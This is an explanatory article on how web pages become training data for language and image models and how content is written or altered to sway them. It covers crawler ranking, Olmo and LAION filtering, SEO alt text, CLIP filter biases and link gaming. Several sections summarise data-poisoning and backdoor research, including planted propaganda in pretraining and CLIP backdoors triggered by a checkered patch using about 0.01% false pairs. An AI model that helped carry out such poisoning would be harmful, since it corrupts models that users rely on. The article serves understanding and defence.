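# How web content is written or altered to influence the AI systems trained on it

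## How a web page becomes training data, and who tries to influence it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human-written text, most of which comes from public web pages. A developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large collection (pretraining), then trains the resulting base model to behave as an assistant (post-training). Anyone who publishes on the web may therefore be supplying training data for a future model, usually without meaning to. Some people do it deliberately, to get a chatbot to recommend their product or repeat their political message, or to make the model worse. Others write pages for search engines, and language models learn from those pages too.

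How much of this reaches a model depends on what happens to a page between publication and training.

### From publication to corpus

An English article about bicycle brakes on a hobbyist's site can become training data only after a crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, fetches it. The best-documented crawler belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit whose public archive of web pages supplies many training corpora. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) puts each monthly crawl at 2 to 3 billion addresses, which is only a sample of the web. The crawler ranks candidates by harmonic centrality, a score that rises as a site gets closer, in number of links, to the rest of the web, and it limits how much it fetches from each host. Site owners can also block crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2025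 more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. If the crawler never fetches the brake article, later filtering cannot recover it, as Paris and colleagues point out.

What comes next is the curation pipeline, the sequence of steps that turns a crawl into a corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for nearly every step:

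| Stage of the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Start: 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| After rule and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix, after quality scoring | 3.15 billion |

First, text-extraction software strips the HTML code from the page and keeps the readable text. The Olmo team then used rules to drop pages from addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too few letters, and pages that repeated themselves or contained common spam phrases. A small program guessed each page's language, and the team kept only the pages it labeled English. A language filter like this can remove a lot of text. In *FineWeb2*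 (2025), the report on a multilingual corpus, only about 40% of the documents extracted from Common Crawl passed as English. The brake article passes all these filters if it looks like an ordinary English article, because none of them checks whether its advice would work on a bicycle.

Removing duplicates discards almost as large a share. Two thirds of what had survived the rules were exact copies, many of them repeated captures of the same site. Among near-copies, the Olmo team kept the most recent capture, so if our hobbyist rewrote the article in 2024, the new version probably replaced the old one. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), by contrast, describes a widely used corpus of 15 trillion tokens (word pieces) whose builders removed near-copies only within each crawl, then applied further rules. A page that stayed online through ten crawls could enter that corpus ten times.

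The last step is quality scoring. A quality classifier is a small model that gives each document a score, and the Olmo team trained theirs to distinguish question-and-answer text and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text. They sorted the web pool into 24 topics and each topic into 20 tiers by score, then sampled more heavily from the top tiers. In the report's example, the bottom 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. The score therefore determines whether and how often the brake article appears in the training data. Some high-scoring documents are used again in a shorter second stage of training, alongside multiple-choice questions that another model wrote from Reddit threads.

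About one in eighty captured documents reaches the final mix. The brake article's inclusion probability is much higher, because the total includes pages in all other languages and dozens of captures of the same page.

These numbers are public because the Allen Institute publishes its data. The leading laboratories mostly do not publish theirs. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) complained in *Data, Data Everywhere* that the developers of most leading models did not explain how they turned raw sources into a training set. Most of the evidence on altered web content therefore comes from open corpora. Open and closed training sets share some sources, and Paris and colleagues name GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM among the models whose web text relies on Common Crawl. But developers also use other crawls and their own filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 245 billion raw pages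 from third-party providers and a selected part of Common Crawl, which the developers filtered with their own classifiers. A survival rate from Olmo's pipeline is some evidence about pipelines built like it, but applying it to a closed pipeline is a guess.

### What a model can learn from a page

A training signal is whatever a model or filter learns from, and a page can supply three sorts.

The obvious one is the page's own text. During pretraining the model reads the text token by token, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model to lower this quantity, the cross-entropy loss, which *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

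L(θ) = −Σₖ log p_θ(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

Here xₖ is the token that comes next on the page, and p_θ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, gave it. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.01 it adds 4.6. The loss depends only on the words on the page and the model's probabilities, not on facts about brakes or anything else in the world. Suppose a share q of the pages that start a certain sentence finish it one way and the rest finish it another way. If nothing else in the text distinguishes the two groups, the average loss is lowest when the model gives the first ending a probability of q. An author who publishes more copies of one ending changes q, and therefore changes the probability that minimizes the loss.

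*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as fitting the distribution of a corpus that "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". According to *Language Models* (2023), a guide for lay readers, a model may encode a false claim, such as that vaccines cause autism, as a pattern if the claim is frequent enough in the training data.

However, something else in the text often does distinguish the groups, because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses an artificial dataset with this property to show that a model can lower its loss by identifying early on whether a text is truthful. The model is still predicting what the page says, so it predicts true continuations for truthful texts and false ones for the others.

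Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested when language models favour correct training data over false data. He trained small models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% there, though smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, and close to 50% once he compared solutions of equal length. Models did somewhat favour the correct solutions over one false rule of a different kind. This is a single-author preprint on toy problems, so it is weak evidence about the web. Still, these models mostly failed to discount consistent errors, and planted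 messages are normally consistent because their authors want one thing repeated.

A page can also supply labels for something else, usually captions for images. Web pages include short descriptions of their pictures, called alt text, for people who use screen readers. Dataset builders pair each picture with its description, and an image model learns from the pairs which words go with which images. If our hobbyist gave a photograph of a brake caliper the alt text "cheap brakes best brakes buy online", that text becomes the caption.

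Marks of popularity or quality, such as links, can also affect whether a page becomes training data. Common Crawl ranks sites by how the web links to them, so a link from a well-connected site makes the crawler more likely to fetch the brake article, even if the linking page's text never enters a corpus. Forum votes can have the same effect when a dataset builder uses them to choose pages.

### Training and retrieval

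A web page can affect a chatbot's answer without being used in training. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question, fetch a few pages and add the text to the model's input. This is called retrieval, and it differs from training mainly in how long the page's effect lasts and who can undo it.

A page can influence a chatbot through retrieval as soon as a search service has indexed it. That influence stops when the owner corrects the page, the search service drops it, or the chatbot's operator blocks the site. Influence through training takes longer to appear and lasts longer. Olmo 3's web data ends on 31 December 2024 and its report appeared about a year later, so an article from January 2025 could not be in its main web corpus. An article that its owner deleted in 2023 could well be there, because the archive keeps its copies. Deleting a page does not change a finished model.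 Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that undoing the damage "may require retraining models from scratch", although they also found that later training as an assistant weakened the preferences they had planted. If the text is still in the archive when the developer builds the next corpus, the next model may learn it again.

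When a chatbot repeats a false claim that appears on a website, the model may have learned the claim in training, the system may have fetched it just before answering, or both. A citation shows that the system fetched the page, but the model might have given the same answer without it. A missing citation doesn't rule out a search, since a product may not list everything it fetched. To find out whether the model can produce the claim from training alone, a tester has to turn search off or use a product that has none. When Kalai and colleagues reported that several chatbots gave wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation, they noted in a footnote that none of the models had searched the web.

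Even that only places the source somewhere in training, without identifying the pages. In 2023 *Language Models* reported no computationally feasible way to trace an answer back to particular documents. With an open corpus, a researcher can search for the claim, but finding it there doesn't show that it caused the answer. Stronger evidence comes from training models on known amounts of planted text, as Graf and colleagues did with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Outsiders can't do that with a leading laboratory's own model. Many reports of manipulated chatbots rely on answers alone and usually don't establish how the text reached the chatbot.

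### Who writes for the machine

Four kinds of author are common, and they are easiest to tell apart by motive. Search optimisers want a page to rank higher in search results, and their trade, search engine optimisation (SEO), is older than chatbots. Marketers want a chatbot to describe a product favourably. Propagandists want it to repeat a political message. Protesters object to AI, or to companies taking their work without asking, and want to keep their work out of training or spoil the training itself. One person can be several of these, and an agency that sells search ranking can easily sell chatbot recommendations too.

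Zhang and colleagues examined 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that discussed or reported some action against AI. In the communities devoted to the dispute over AI, 55.8% of the actions targeted crawling or pretraining data. Most of those involved image cloaking, which means altering a picture slightly so that models learn the wrong thing from it. Data poisoning in the narrower sense made up only 4.6% of all the actions. Another 64 concerned crawler tarpits, programs that answer a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages. Tarpits are mainly meant to waste the crawler's time, and any effect on a model is a by-product.

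Security researchers add a fifth figure, a hypothetical attacker defined by a set of assumptions. Graf and colleagues assume that the attacker can use the web as any visitor or site owner can, but has no access to the developer's code, data or model and does not know which pages the crawler will take. They consider two aims. One, shared by propagandists and marketers, is to reach people through the model by getting it to produce particular claims or recommendations. The other, shared by some protesters, is to make the model itself worse.

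The search optimiser does not fit that scheme, because the effect on the model is incidental distortion rather than poisoning. Data poisoning means deliberately placing content in training data to change the resulting model. Incidental distortion happens when a model learns from text that somebody wrote for a search engine or for customers. The difference is the author's intention, which the page does not record, so particular cases can be hard to classify.

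The incidental kind of influence can be very large in Chinese web text. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, measured how much of the vocabulary in 11 open corpora came from pornography, gambling, unofficial gaming and video sites, or was anomalous. The share ranged from 0.50% in the cleanest corpus to 83.38% in the worst. In the Chinese part of Common Crawl, it was 35% in 2021 and almost 80% in 2026. These percentages cover only tokens of three or more Chinese characters, and since most ordinary Chinese words are shorter, they probably overstate the share of all text. The audit did not measure why the text was written, but casino advertisements are presumably aimed at gamblers and at the search engines that refer them.

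*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, reports a page in one open corpus that was mostly ordinary news but had gambling text at the beginning and end. One gambling phrase occurred 67 times. The text looks like search spam, though nobody asked whoever added it what it was for.

The same study used GPT-4o's vocabulary of tokens to infer what was in the unpublished text OpenAI used. A vocabulary is built by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pieces of text, so a long phrase becomes a single token only if it was very common in that text. Zhang and colleagues examined the long Chinese tokens in the vocabulary OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and classed 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted, most of them gambling or pornographic phrases. Because OpenAI has not published the data, nobody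 can check directly how common these phrases were, and the text used to build the vocabulary may differ from the text used to train the model. The effect on the model is easier to observe. When asked to repeat a long Chinese token, GPT-4o succeeded 96% of the time with ordinary tokens but 54% of the time with polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose vocabulary contains none of the polluted phrases, repeated both kinds perfectly.

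## Image descriptions written for search engines

Search spam also reaches image models, because the alt text on web pages supplies many of their training captions.

### Why shops write alt text for search engines

Alt text is the description of a picture in its HTML tag. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), search engines rely on alt text to work out what a picture shows, so many site owners write it to help their pages appear in search results rather than to help people who use screen readers.

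The incentive to write image descriptions for search engines grew in the late 2010s. *Image Synthesis Has an SEO Problem*, an article from Metaphysic, a company that sells AI-generated content, traces this to two changes at Google. In 2018 Google removed a button that opened a picture directly from the search results, so people had to visit the site that hosted the picture to see it. In 2019 a Google employee announced that the company would put more effort into image and video search. A shop that ranked well in image search could then expect more visitors, and guides to writing alt text multiplied.

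Much of this writing is honest, as when a seller puts the names of the product and the shop in the tag. The abuses are keyword stuffing, or repeating the term the owner wants to rank for, and hijacking, or adding popular terms that have nothing to do with the picture. Metaphysic shows concept art whose caption correctly names the video game *Far Cry 4* and then continues with search terms for furniture. Google may rank such a page lower, but programs that collect pictures for datasets usually don't check rankings, so the caption can still enter a dataset. Whoever added the furniture terms presumably wanted visitors and wasn't thinking about image models, so this is incidental distortion rather than data poisoning.

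Some platforms supply such text in bulk. In their 2024 visual investigation *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp examined LAION-5B, a set of nearly 6 billion captioned pictures that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. They found 140 million pairs (2.4%) from Shopify, whose merchants often write alt text with search ranking in mind. Another 155 million came from Pinterest, where users learned to write alt text because the site builds its visible captions from it. A further 72 million came from SlidePlayer, a presentation-sharing site that appears to fill in alt text automatically with the words on the slide. Buschek and Thorp conclude that alt text mostly describes "what the site's owners want algorithms to see". They support this with examples, not a count, so the share of Shopify captions that merchants wrote for ranking is unknown.

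Dataset builders used these descriptions because they were free. Metaphysic calculates that paying people to describe 2.3 billion pictures would cost $23 million, even at one cent each.

### From an HTML tag to a training pair

One of Buschek and Thorp's examples from LAION-5B is a product photograph from a swimwear shop. With an invented file name, its tag would look like this:

`<img src="sunglasses.jpg" alt="Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear">`

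*LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021), the report on LAION's earlier and smaller dataset, gives the best description of how images and their alt text are then collected. Common Crawl publishes files that list the tags on each captured page, and the LAION team searched those files for image tags with alt text. They took each picture's address and alt text, ignored the rest of the page, including any product description or price, and then downloaded the picture.

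The team dropped pairs with alt text of fewer than five characters or a picture file smaller than 5 kilobytes. The sunglasses caption has 44 characters, so it passes. They also removed repeats of the same address and text. A model called CLIP then scored how well each picture matched its text, and the team discarded every pair below a threshold. They also used CLIP to filter out illegal content.

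The dataset keeps only one table row for the shop's page. The row holds the picture's address, the caption, the match score, the picture's size, any Creative Commons licence and a tag with an estimate of whether the picture is sexual. It doesn't contain the picture, so anyone who trains on the dataset has to download the picture again, and by then the site may serve a different one.

No person checks the dataset row that pairs the photograph of sunglasses with its six-word description. Buschek and Thorp calculate that one person working full-time would need 781 years to look at every picture in LAION-5B for one second each. The model therefore receives the photograph and all six words, with nothing to mark which three describe the sunglasses and which three name the shop.

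### What a model learns from the pair

CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model, was trained on image-text pairs and is the usual tool for filtering them. One of its two neural networks turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector with the same number of entries. When both vectors are scaled to length 1, their dot product is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the vectors point in similar directions.

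Training pushes up the similarity of real pairs and pushes down that of all other combinations. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, trained a similar Google model called ALIGN. For a batch of N pairs, they write one half of the objective as:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/σ) ]

Here xᵢ is the vector of picture i, yⱼ is the vector of caption j, and σ is a scaling factor that the model learns. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the picture's own caption out of all N captions in the batch. The other half of the objective matches each caption to its picture in the same way. CLIP's objective has the same form.

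ALIGN's batches had 16,384 image-caption pairs. A model that could not distinguish between the captions would give each one a probability of 1/16,384, for a loss of 9.7. In ALIGN, the temperature σ settled near 1/64, which makes the model very sensitive to small differences in similarity. If one caption's similarity to a picture is 0.05 higher than another's, it gets about 25 times the probability.

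The objective rewards any words that help tell a picture apart from the others in the batch, whether or not they describe it. Suppose the swimwear shop photographs everything against the same pink wall. "Chynna Dolls Swimwear" then helps the model as much as "heart shaped" does, and the model learns to connect the shop's name with pink walls. The furniture terms on a single piece of game art would teach it very little, but if one site put the same terms on ten thousand pieces, the model would learn to connect them with game art.

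Image generators use the same pairs to learn to produce a picture from a caption. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney both learned partly from LAION-5B. When Metaphysic prompted an early version of Stable Diffusion with several corporate slogans, it produced very specific images, presumably because few other pictures had those phrases in their captions.

### What the similarity filter removes and what it keeps

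The LAION filter is a single comparison. It keeps a pair if

cos(picture, caption) ≥ t

and drops it otherwise. For LAION-400M the team set t at 0.3 after looking at examples. For LAION-5B they used 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the caption's language, and chose the value by training a model on a sample and testing it on standard benchmarks.

Hong and colleagues put LAION-5B at 50 billion pairs before the filter, which means the filter removed nearly nine in ten. The removed pairs should include those whose captions match no particular picture, such as "1920x1080", an example from ALIGN's raw data.

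However, the filter scores the caption as a whole, so a caption can pass because part of it is accurate, even if the rest is not. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found what appears to be this problem in LAION-400M. A category of harmless pictures had captions that often included a proper description but also sexual or offensive tags, and all of them had scored at least 0.3.

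The filter can also score a false caption above a true one. Birhane and colleagues used CLIP to score two captions they had written for a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The one that called her an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. Only the housewife caption would pass LAION-400M's threshold. The astronaut caption would have been borderline at LAION-5B's lower threshold. For a portrait of Barack Obama, a conspiracy theory about his birth scored above LAION-400M's threshold and a correct description scored below it. The researchers constructed these cases to show a weakness, so we can't infer from them how often it happens.

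Buschek and Thorp counted 937 million pairs in LAION-5B, 16% of the total, with scores within 0.01 of the cut-off. Raising the cut-off by that amount would have removed all of them, six or seven times as many pairs as Shopify contributed. These pairs aren't necessarily bad, but their inclusion depended on a small technical choice.

The highest scores often go to pictures of text. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software over almost 2 billion pictures in the English part of LAION-5B and found printed words in 54.6% of them. In a third of all pictures, at least one printed word also appeared in the caption. About 15% of all caption words were printed in the picture, or 30% counting near-matches, which allow for software errors. Posters, book covers, advertisements and slides were common among the high-scoring pictures.

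To find out whether the printed words caused the high scores, Lin and colleagues erased them digitally and scored the pictures again:

| Version of the picture | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Pictures with printed text, unchanged | 0.336 |
| Same pictures, patches erased at random | 0.326 |
| Same pictures, all printed text erased | 0.297 |
| Pictures that never had text | 0.322 |

Erasing random patches of similar size lowered the score by 0.010, while erasing the text lowered it by 0.038, so most of the drop comes from losing the words, not from damaging the picture. An advertisement whose alt text repeats its printed slogan therefore has an advantage over a plain photograph with a good description. *T-MARS* (2023) proposes masking the printed text when filtering. This only requires software to find the text, not to read it, and takes a tenth of the computation of an earlier method that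 compared the printed words with the caption.

### Whom the filter leaves out, and which words it leaves distorted

The most systematic audit of CLIP filtering used CommonPool, the unfiltered collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl in the DataComp research benchmark. Hong and colleagues took its smallest version, with 12.8 million pairs, and applied the standard filter, which keeps the 30% with the highest scores. They compared how often different kinds of pairs passed.

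Most of the 20 large sites with the highest pass rates were stock-photo agencies or online shops, and stock photography passed 20 percentage points more often than the next category. Stock-photo agencies have a reason to describe their pictures accurately, since they make money when buyers find the right one, so their high pass rate is not necessarily a distortion. Still, a filter meant to remove noise also raises the share of pictures that somebody is trying to sell.

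Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms. Captions in English passed 48% of the time, compared with an average of 30%, while sites from non-Western countries generally had low pass rates. Hong and colleagues also had face-recognition software label 11,000 pictures that each showed one face. Faces labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Among children and teenagers, however, girls' pictures passed more often than boys'.

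Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the software's labels for sex and age are unreliable for some groups. The audit also does not establish that the filter reacts to the people in the pictures. A group's pictures may come from sites where nobody writes proper alt text, and then even an unbiased filter would drop more of them. Either way, the training data shifts towards people and places that other websites already show a lot. The explanation for English is fairly clear, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions.

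In their audit, Hong and colleagues also found that the filter removed most sexually explicit captions. Of the 211 they identified among roughly 400,000 pairs whose websites they could categorise, only 11 (5%) passed, compared with 30% of pairs in general. However, they estimate that between 250,000 and 450,000 explicit captions would pass in the full collection.

In an earlier audit, Birhane and colleagues studied what those captions do to ordinary words. They had typed harmless words, including "Asian", "Indian" and "Aunty", into LAION's search page for the 400-million-pair dataset and got pornographic pictures. The search page used CLIP, so the fault might have been in the search rather than the data. To check, they downloaded all the captions and searched them for three words. For each match, they looked for any of seven terms, including "porn", "adult" and "hot", in the caption or the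 picture's address.

| Word | Captions that contain it | Share with a sexual term |
|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% |

These percentages may be too high. The paper doesn't specify whether "hot" had to be a separate word, and if it didn't, every "photo" in a caption or an address counted as a sexual term. LAION had tagged 9,327 of the 11,782 suspicious "Desi" pairs as unlikely to be sexual. Birhane and colleagues take this as proof that the tag was unreliable, but an overly broad word search would produce the same pattern. They also don't give a rate for other words as a comparison. The search results are cruder evidence, but they support the same conclusion because the pictures visibly came from pornographic sites.

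A plausible explanation is that pornographic sites label their pictures with the terms their customers search for, including ethnic groups and family relationships. Families who post wedding photographs have little reason to write "Desi" in the alt text.

### Whether more data cancels the noise

Before most of the audits appeared, Jia and colleagues had answered complaints about alt text by arguing that the size of a very large dataset "can make up for its noise". They trained ALIGN on 1.8 billion pairs of images and alt text with only light filtering, which removed captions shared by more than ten pictures, captions shorter than 3 or longer than 20 words, and captions with very rare words. To test their argument, they trained the same model on different amounts of ALIGN data and on Conceptual Captions, a carefully cleaned set of about 3 million pairs.

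| Training data | Right caption found first | Right picture found first | Object recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million cleaned pairs | 18.9% | 15.5% | 48.7% |
| 3 million ALIGN pairs | 8.1% | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| 6 million ALIGN pairs | 15.8% | 11.9% | 47.9% |
| 12 million ALIGN pairs | 23.8% | 17.5% | 51.4% |
| All ALIGN pairs | 55.4% | 41.7% | 69.3% |

The claim is correct on these benchmarks. The cleaned set did much better when both sets were the same size, but the noisy set did better on every test when it was four times as large, and noisy data is far easier to get in large amounts.

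Birhane and colleagues object to the reasoning that wrong captions will average out against right ones elsewhere in the dataset. Whether they do depends on how they are wrong. Suppose 34% of the captions with a certain word are wrong, and the errors are random and spread evenly over a thousand unrelated subjects. Each wrong subject then gets 0.034% of the captions and the right one gets 66%, almost 2,000 times as much. A model will easily learn the right subject, and more data will make it stand out even more clearly.

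Now suppose that the 34% are all wrong in the same way because the same trade wrote them. If a model is trained on n captions containing the word, about 34% of them will belong to sexual pictures, with a sampling error of about √(0.34 × 0.66 / n). That is 4.7 percentage points for 100 captions and 0.5 points for 10,000. More data from the same web brings the model closer to the web's 34%, not to the share among South Asian people's own photographs. Krestnikov found a similar difference in small language models, which mostly coped with random errors in their maths problems but mostly failed when the errors were consistent.

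Captions written for search engines tend to contain similar errors, because sellers follow the same guides and compete for the same popular terms. ALIGN's filter removes captions shared by more than ten pictures, so it catches a shop name used alone as the caption for a whole catalogue. If the shop adds its name to each product's name, every caption is different and the rule no longer applies.

The audits and the ALIGN results are compatible. ALIGN's benchmarks test everyday scenes and objects, which have huge numbers of captions from many kinds of author. A model can score well on them and still have learned a pornographic meaning for "Desi". Jia and colleagues recommended further analysis of harmful alt text before the model was used in practice.

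None of these studies trained two models that differed only in the number of commercial captions in their training data, so the size of the effect on a finished model remains uncertain. In the closest experiment, Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on parts of LAION selected by how much the captions repeated words printed in the images. Models trained on captions that repeated those words became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability to recognise, without further training, things in pictures. Lin and colleagues also found that a model trained on LAION's English data, which OpenAI's CLIP had filtered, relied more on printed text than OpenAI's CLIP did. This would be expected if the filter passed on its bias towards printed text and the new model learned it more strongly.

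### How few wrong captions an attacker needs

If sellers can distort a model by accident, someone who writes false captions on purpose might do it with much less text. To measure how much less, Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, chose a photograph and a wrong label at random, added the photograph to the training data a few times with captions that contained the wrong label, and trained a CLIP model. They then used the model to classify the photograph into one of 1,000 classes.

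Three false pairs among 3 million produced the chosen wrong answer 40% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. In a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 false ones produced it 20% of the time. The models' general accuracy did not fall measurably, so a developer who checked only benchmark scores would not have noticed the problem.

A second experiment planted a backdoor that made the model give the attacker's label to any picture containing a small checkered patch. This was harder than targeting one photograph because the model had to learn a rule. The attack needed about 300 false pairs out of 3 million, or 0.01%, to succeed half the time. Earlier backdoor attacks on models trained on hand-labelled data, where the attacker left the labels correct, had needed about 1% on average.

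A large dataset gives little protection against this attack because millions of correct captions for other pictures don't contradict a false caption for the attacker's photograph. Carlini and Terzis attribute their success to the model partly memorising its training pairs. Rare words are vulnerable for a similar reason, even without an attack. Only 0.008% of LAION-400M's captions contained "Desi", so a fairly small group of websites could determine most of what a model learned about the word.

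These numbers may not apply directly to a model trained on LAION-5B. The larger of the two test datasets was about one four-hundredth the size of LAION-5B, and the models went through the data 30 times, which encourages memorising. Carlini and Terzis also put the false pairs straight into the training set. On the open web, an attacker would first need the crawler to find them, and a similarity filter might reject a caption that plainly contradicts its picture. However, Carlini and Terzis point out that developers designed such cleaning steps to remove accidental noise, not to stop an adversary.

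Later researchers extended the method. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes attacks that optimise the trigger and attacks on federated training, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Protest tools such as Nightshade instead alter the picture while the caption stays plausible.

### Rewriting the captions by machine

Filtering can only choose among existing captions. The alternative is to keep the picture and have a model write a better caption. This replaces the commercial text with text meant to describe the picture rather than sell a product.

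An early large-scale version was *VeCLIP* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from a team mostly at Apple. The team observed that asking a language model to rephrase alt text achieves little, since the model has no access to the picture. For example, "Ring Car Cam" became another name for a car camera. They therefore used LLaVA, a model that accepts pictures, to describe each picture in fewer than 20 words from the picture alone. Vicuna, a language model, then merged this description with the alt text into one sentence. They did this for 300 million pictures and discarded none for having a poor caption, so a picture that CLIP would have filtered out could stay.

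The results were good. With 12 million pairs, the new captions improved the model's ability to match pictures and texts by up to 25.2% on two standard tests. The paper's examples show what happened to individual captions:

| Alt text | After rewriting |
|---|---|
| 112 Lafayette Dr. | A house with a white roof, a porch and a garden, at that address |
| Ring Car Cam | A hand holding a smartphone with Ring Car Cam, watching a car on a road |
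| A large condo for surfers | A small, modern home with a patio and a stone wall |
| 9 Misconceptions About Alcohol | A glass of beer on a table with a lit candle |

(The entries are shortened.) The rewriting removed a sales pitch and a headline that no one could have guessed from the picture. It also changed a large condo to a small home, which may be a correction or an error. The brand name remained because the second model had instructions to combine both sources. Merging therefore makes a caption more descriptive but not necessarily less commercial, and a hijacked keyword could survive in the same way.

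Discarding the alt text would remove the keywords, but also information that the picture doesn't contain. In an example from Metaphysic, a CLIP-based tool described the scene in a painting of an eagle much better than the seller's caption did, but it named the wrong artist, while the seller had named the right one. The same problem arises with street addresses, places that look like other places, and products without a visible label. Later captioning models should make fewer mistakes about what is in a picture, but they can't recover a name that was only in the text.

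Machine captions are also more alike than human ones. Lai and colleagues worried that this uniform style would make the data less varied, so they trained the model on either the rewritten caption or the shop's original alt text, chosen at random with equal probability.

A captioning model can also inherit errors from web captions. LLaVA processes images with CLIP's image encoder, and OpenAI trained CLIP on captions collected from the web. If CLIP has learned to associate a word with the wrong kind of picture, a captioner built on it may repeat that association in millions of new captions, in fluent prose that no spam rule would catch. Nicolas Müller, a researcher on mislabelled data, told Metaphysic more generally that having models correct their own training labels is an attempt to "create information out of thin air". Human-written descriptions for part of the data would supply independent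 information, but they are expensive, which is why dataset builders turned to alt text in the first place.

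## Gaming the signals of popularity and quality

Dataset builders also can't afford to pay people to read billions of documents, so they choose pages using judgements that the web already contains. A link suggests that somebody thought a page was worth visiting, and a vote or a star suggests that somebody liked it. A quality classifier extends a limited set of judgements to the whole crawl. People can fake all of these signals, usually for reasons unrelated to AI.

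### Links

PageRank, the formula behind Google's early success, scores a page by the scores of the pages that link to it. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*, a page of figures about the links in its archive, gives a simplified version:

PR(v) = Σ PR(u) / L(u)

The sum runs over every page u that links to v, and L(u) is the number of links on u. A page with a score of 6 and three links passes 2 to each page it links to. The full formula multiplies this sum by a damping factor, usually 0.85, and divides the remaining 15% of the total score equally among all N pages on the web. Even a page without incoming links has a score of 0.15/N, which is why link farms work. If a casino's owner publishes 1,000 empty pages that link only to the casino, each passes on 0.85 × 0.15/N. Together they add 127.5/N to the casino's score, which is 127.5 times the average page's score.

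Google also used the words of a link as a description of the page it led to, and pranksters exploited this in a practice called Google bombing. In 2003 bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography, which then became the top result for a phrase it didn't contain. A language model is less exposed to this trick, because text extraction normally keeps the words of a link and drops the address. In the extracted text, only articles about the prank still connect the phrase with the biography.

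Links affect training data mainly through the crawler. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's staff about how they choose pages. Until 2016 they relied mostly on lists of addresses that other organisations donated. When the donations dwindled, they needed to find good addresses themselves, and simply following links from page to page brought in a lot of link spam. They decided to rank sites by harmonic centrality, which they considered better at avoiding spam than other measures:

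H(v) = Σ 1 / d(v, u)

Here d(v, u) is the number of steps between sites v and u along the shortest chain of links. Suppose a central site is three steps from 60 million others. If it links to the casino, the casino is at most four steps from all of them, which gives it a score of at least 15 million. A farm of 1,000 otherwise unconnected sites adds only 1,000 to the score. The farm needs 1,000 separate sites because Common Crawl scores whole sites, not single pages.

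Harmonic centrality makes link farms nearly useless but a single link from the right site very valuable. It gives full credit for a link from a site that links to very many others, whereas PageRank divides a page's score among all its links.

According to the Mozilla Foundation, Common Crawl uses a domain's score to decide whether to include the domain and how many of its pages to fetch, and it adds points for pages it has not fetched recently. Every page starts with its domain's score, so a spammer who publishes on a respected platform benefits from the platform's reputation. Staff also use some rules to identify spam and intervene manually when the crawler gets trapped in a network of junk pages.

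Search optimisers now follow these rankings. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) describes a free tool that shows the rank of about 18 million domains, and reports that optimisers use the data to choose where to seek links. Burns works for Common Crawl and in search optimisation at the software company Intuit. Optimisers believe that a higher rank leads to more frequent crawling, therefore more copies in the archive, and therefore more weight in training. Common Crawl, which runs the crawler, confirms that higher-ranked domains are crawled more often. Whether extra copies add weight in training depends on how a dataset's builders handle duplicates. Extra captures of an unchanged page could increase its weight in FineWeb, but hardly in the Olmo team's corpus.

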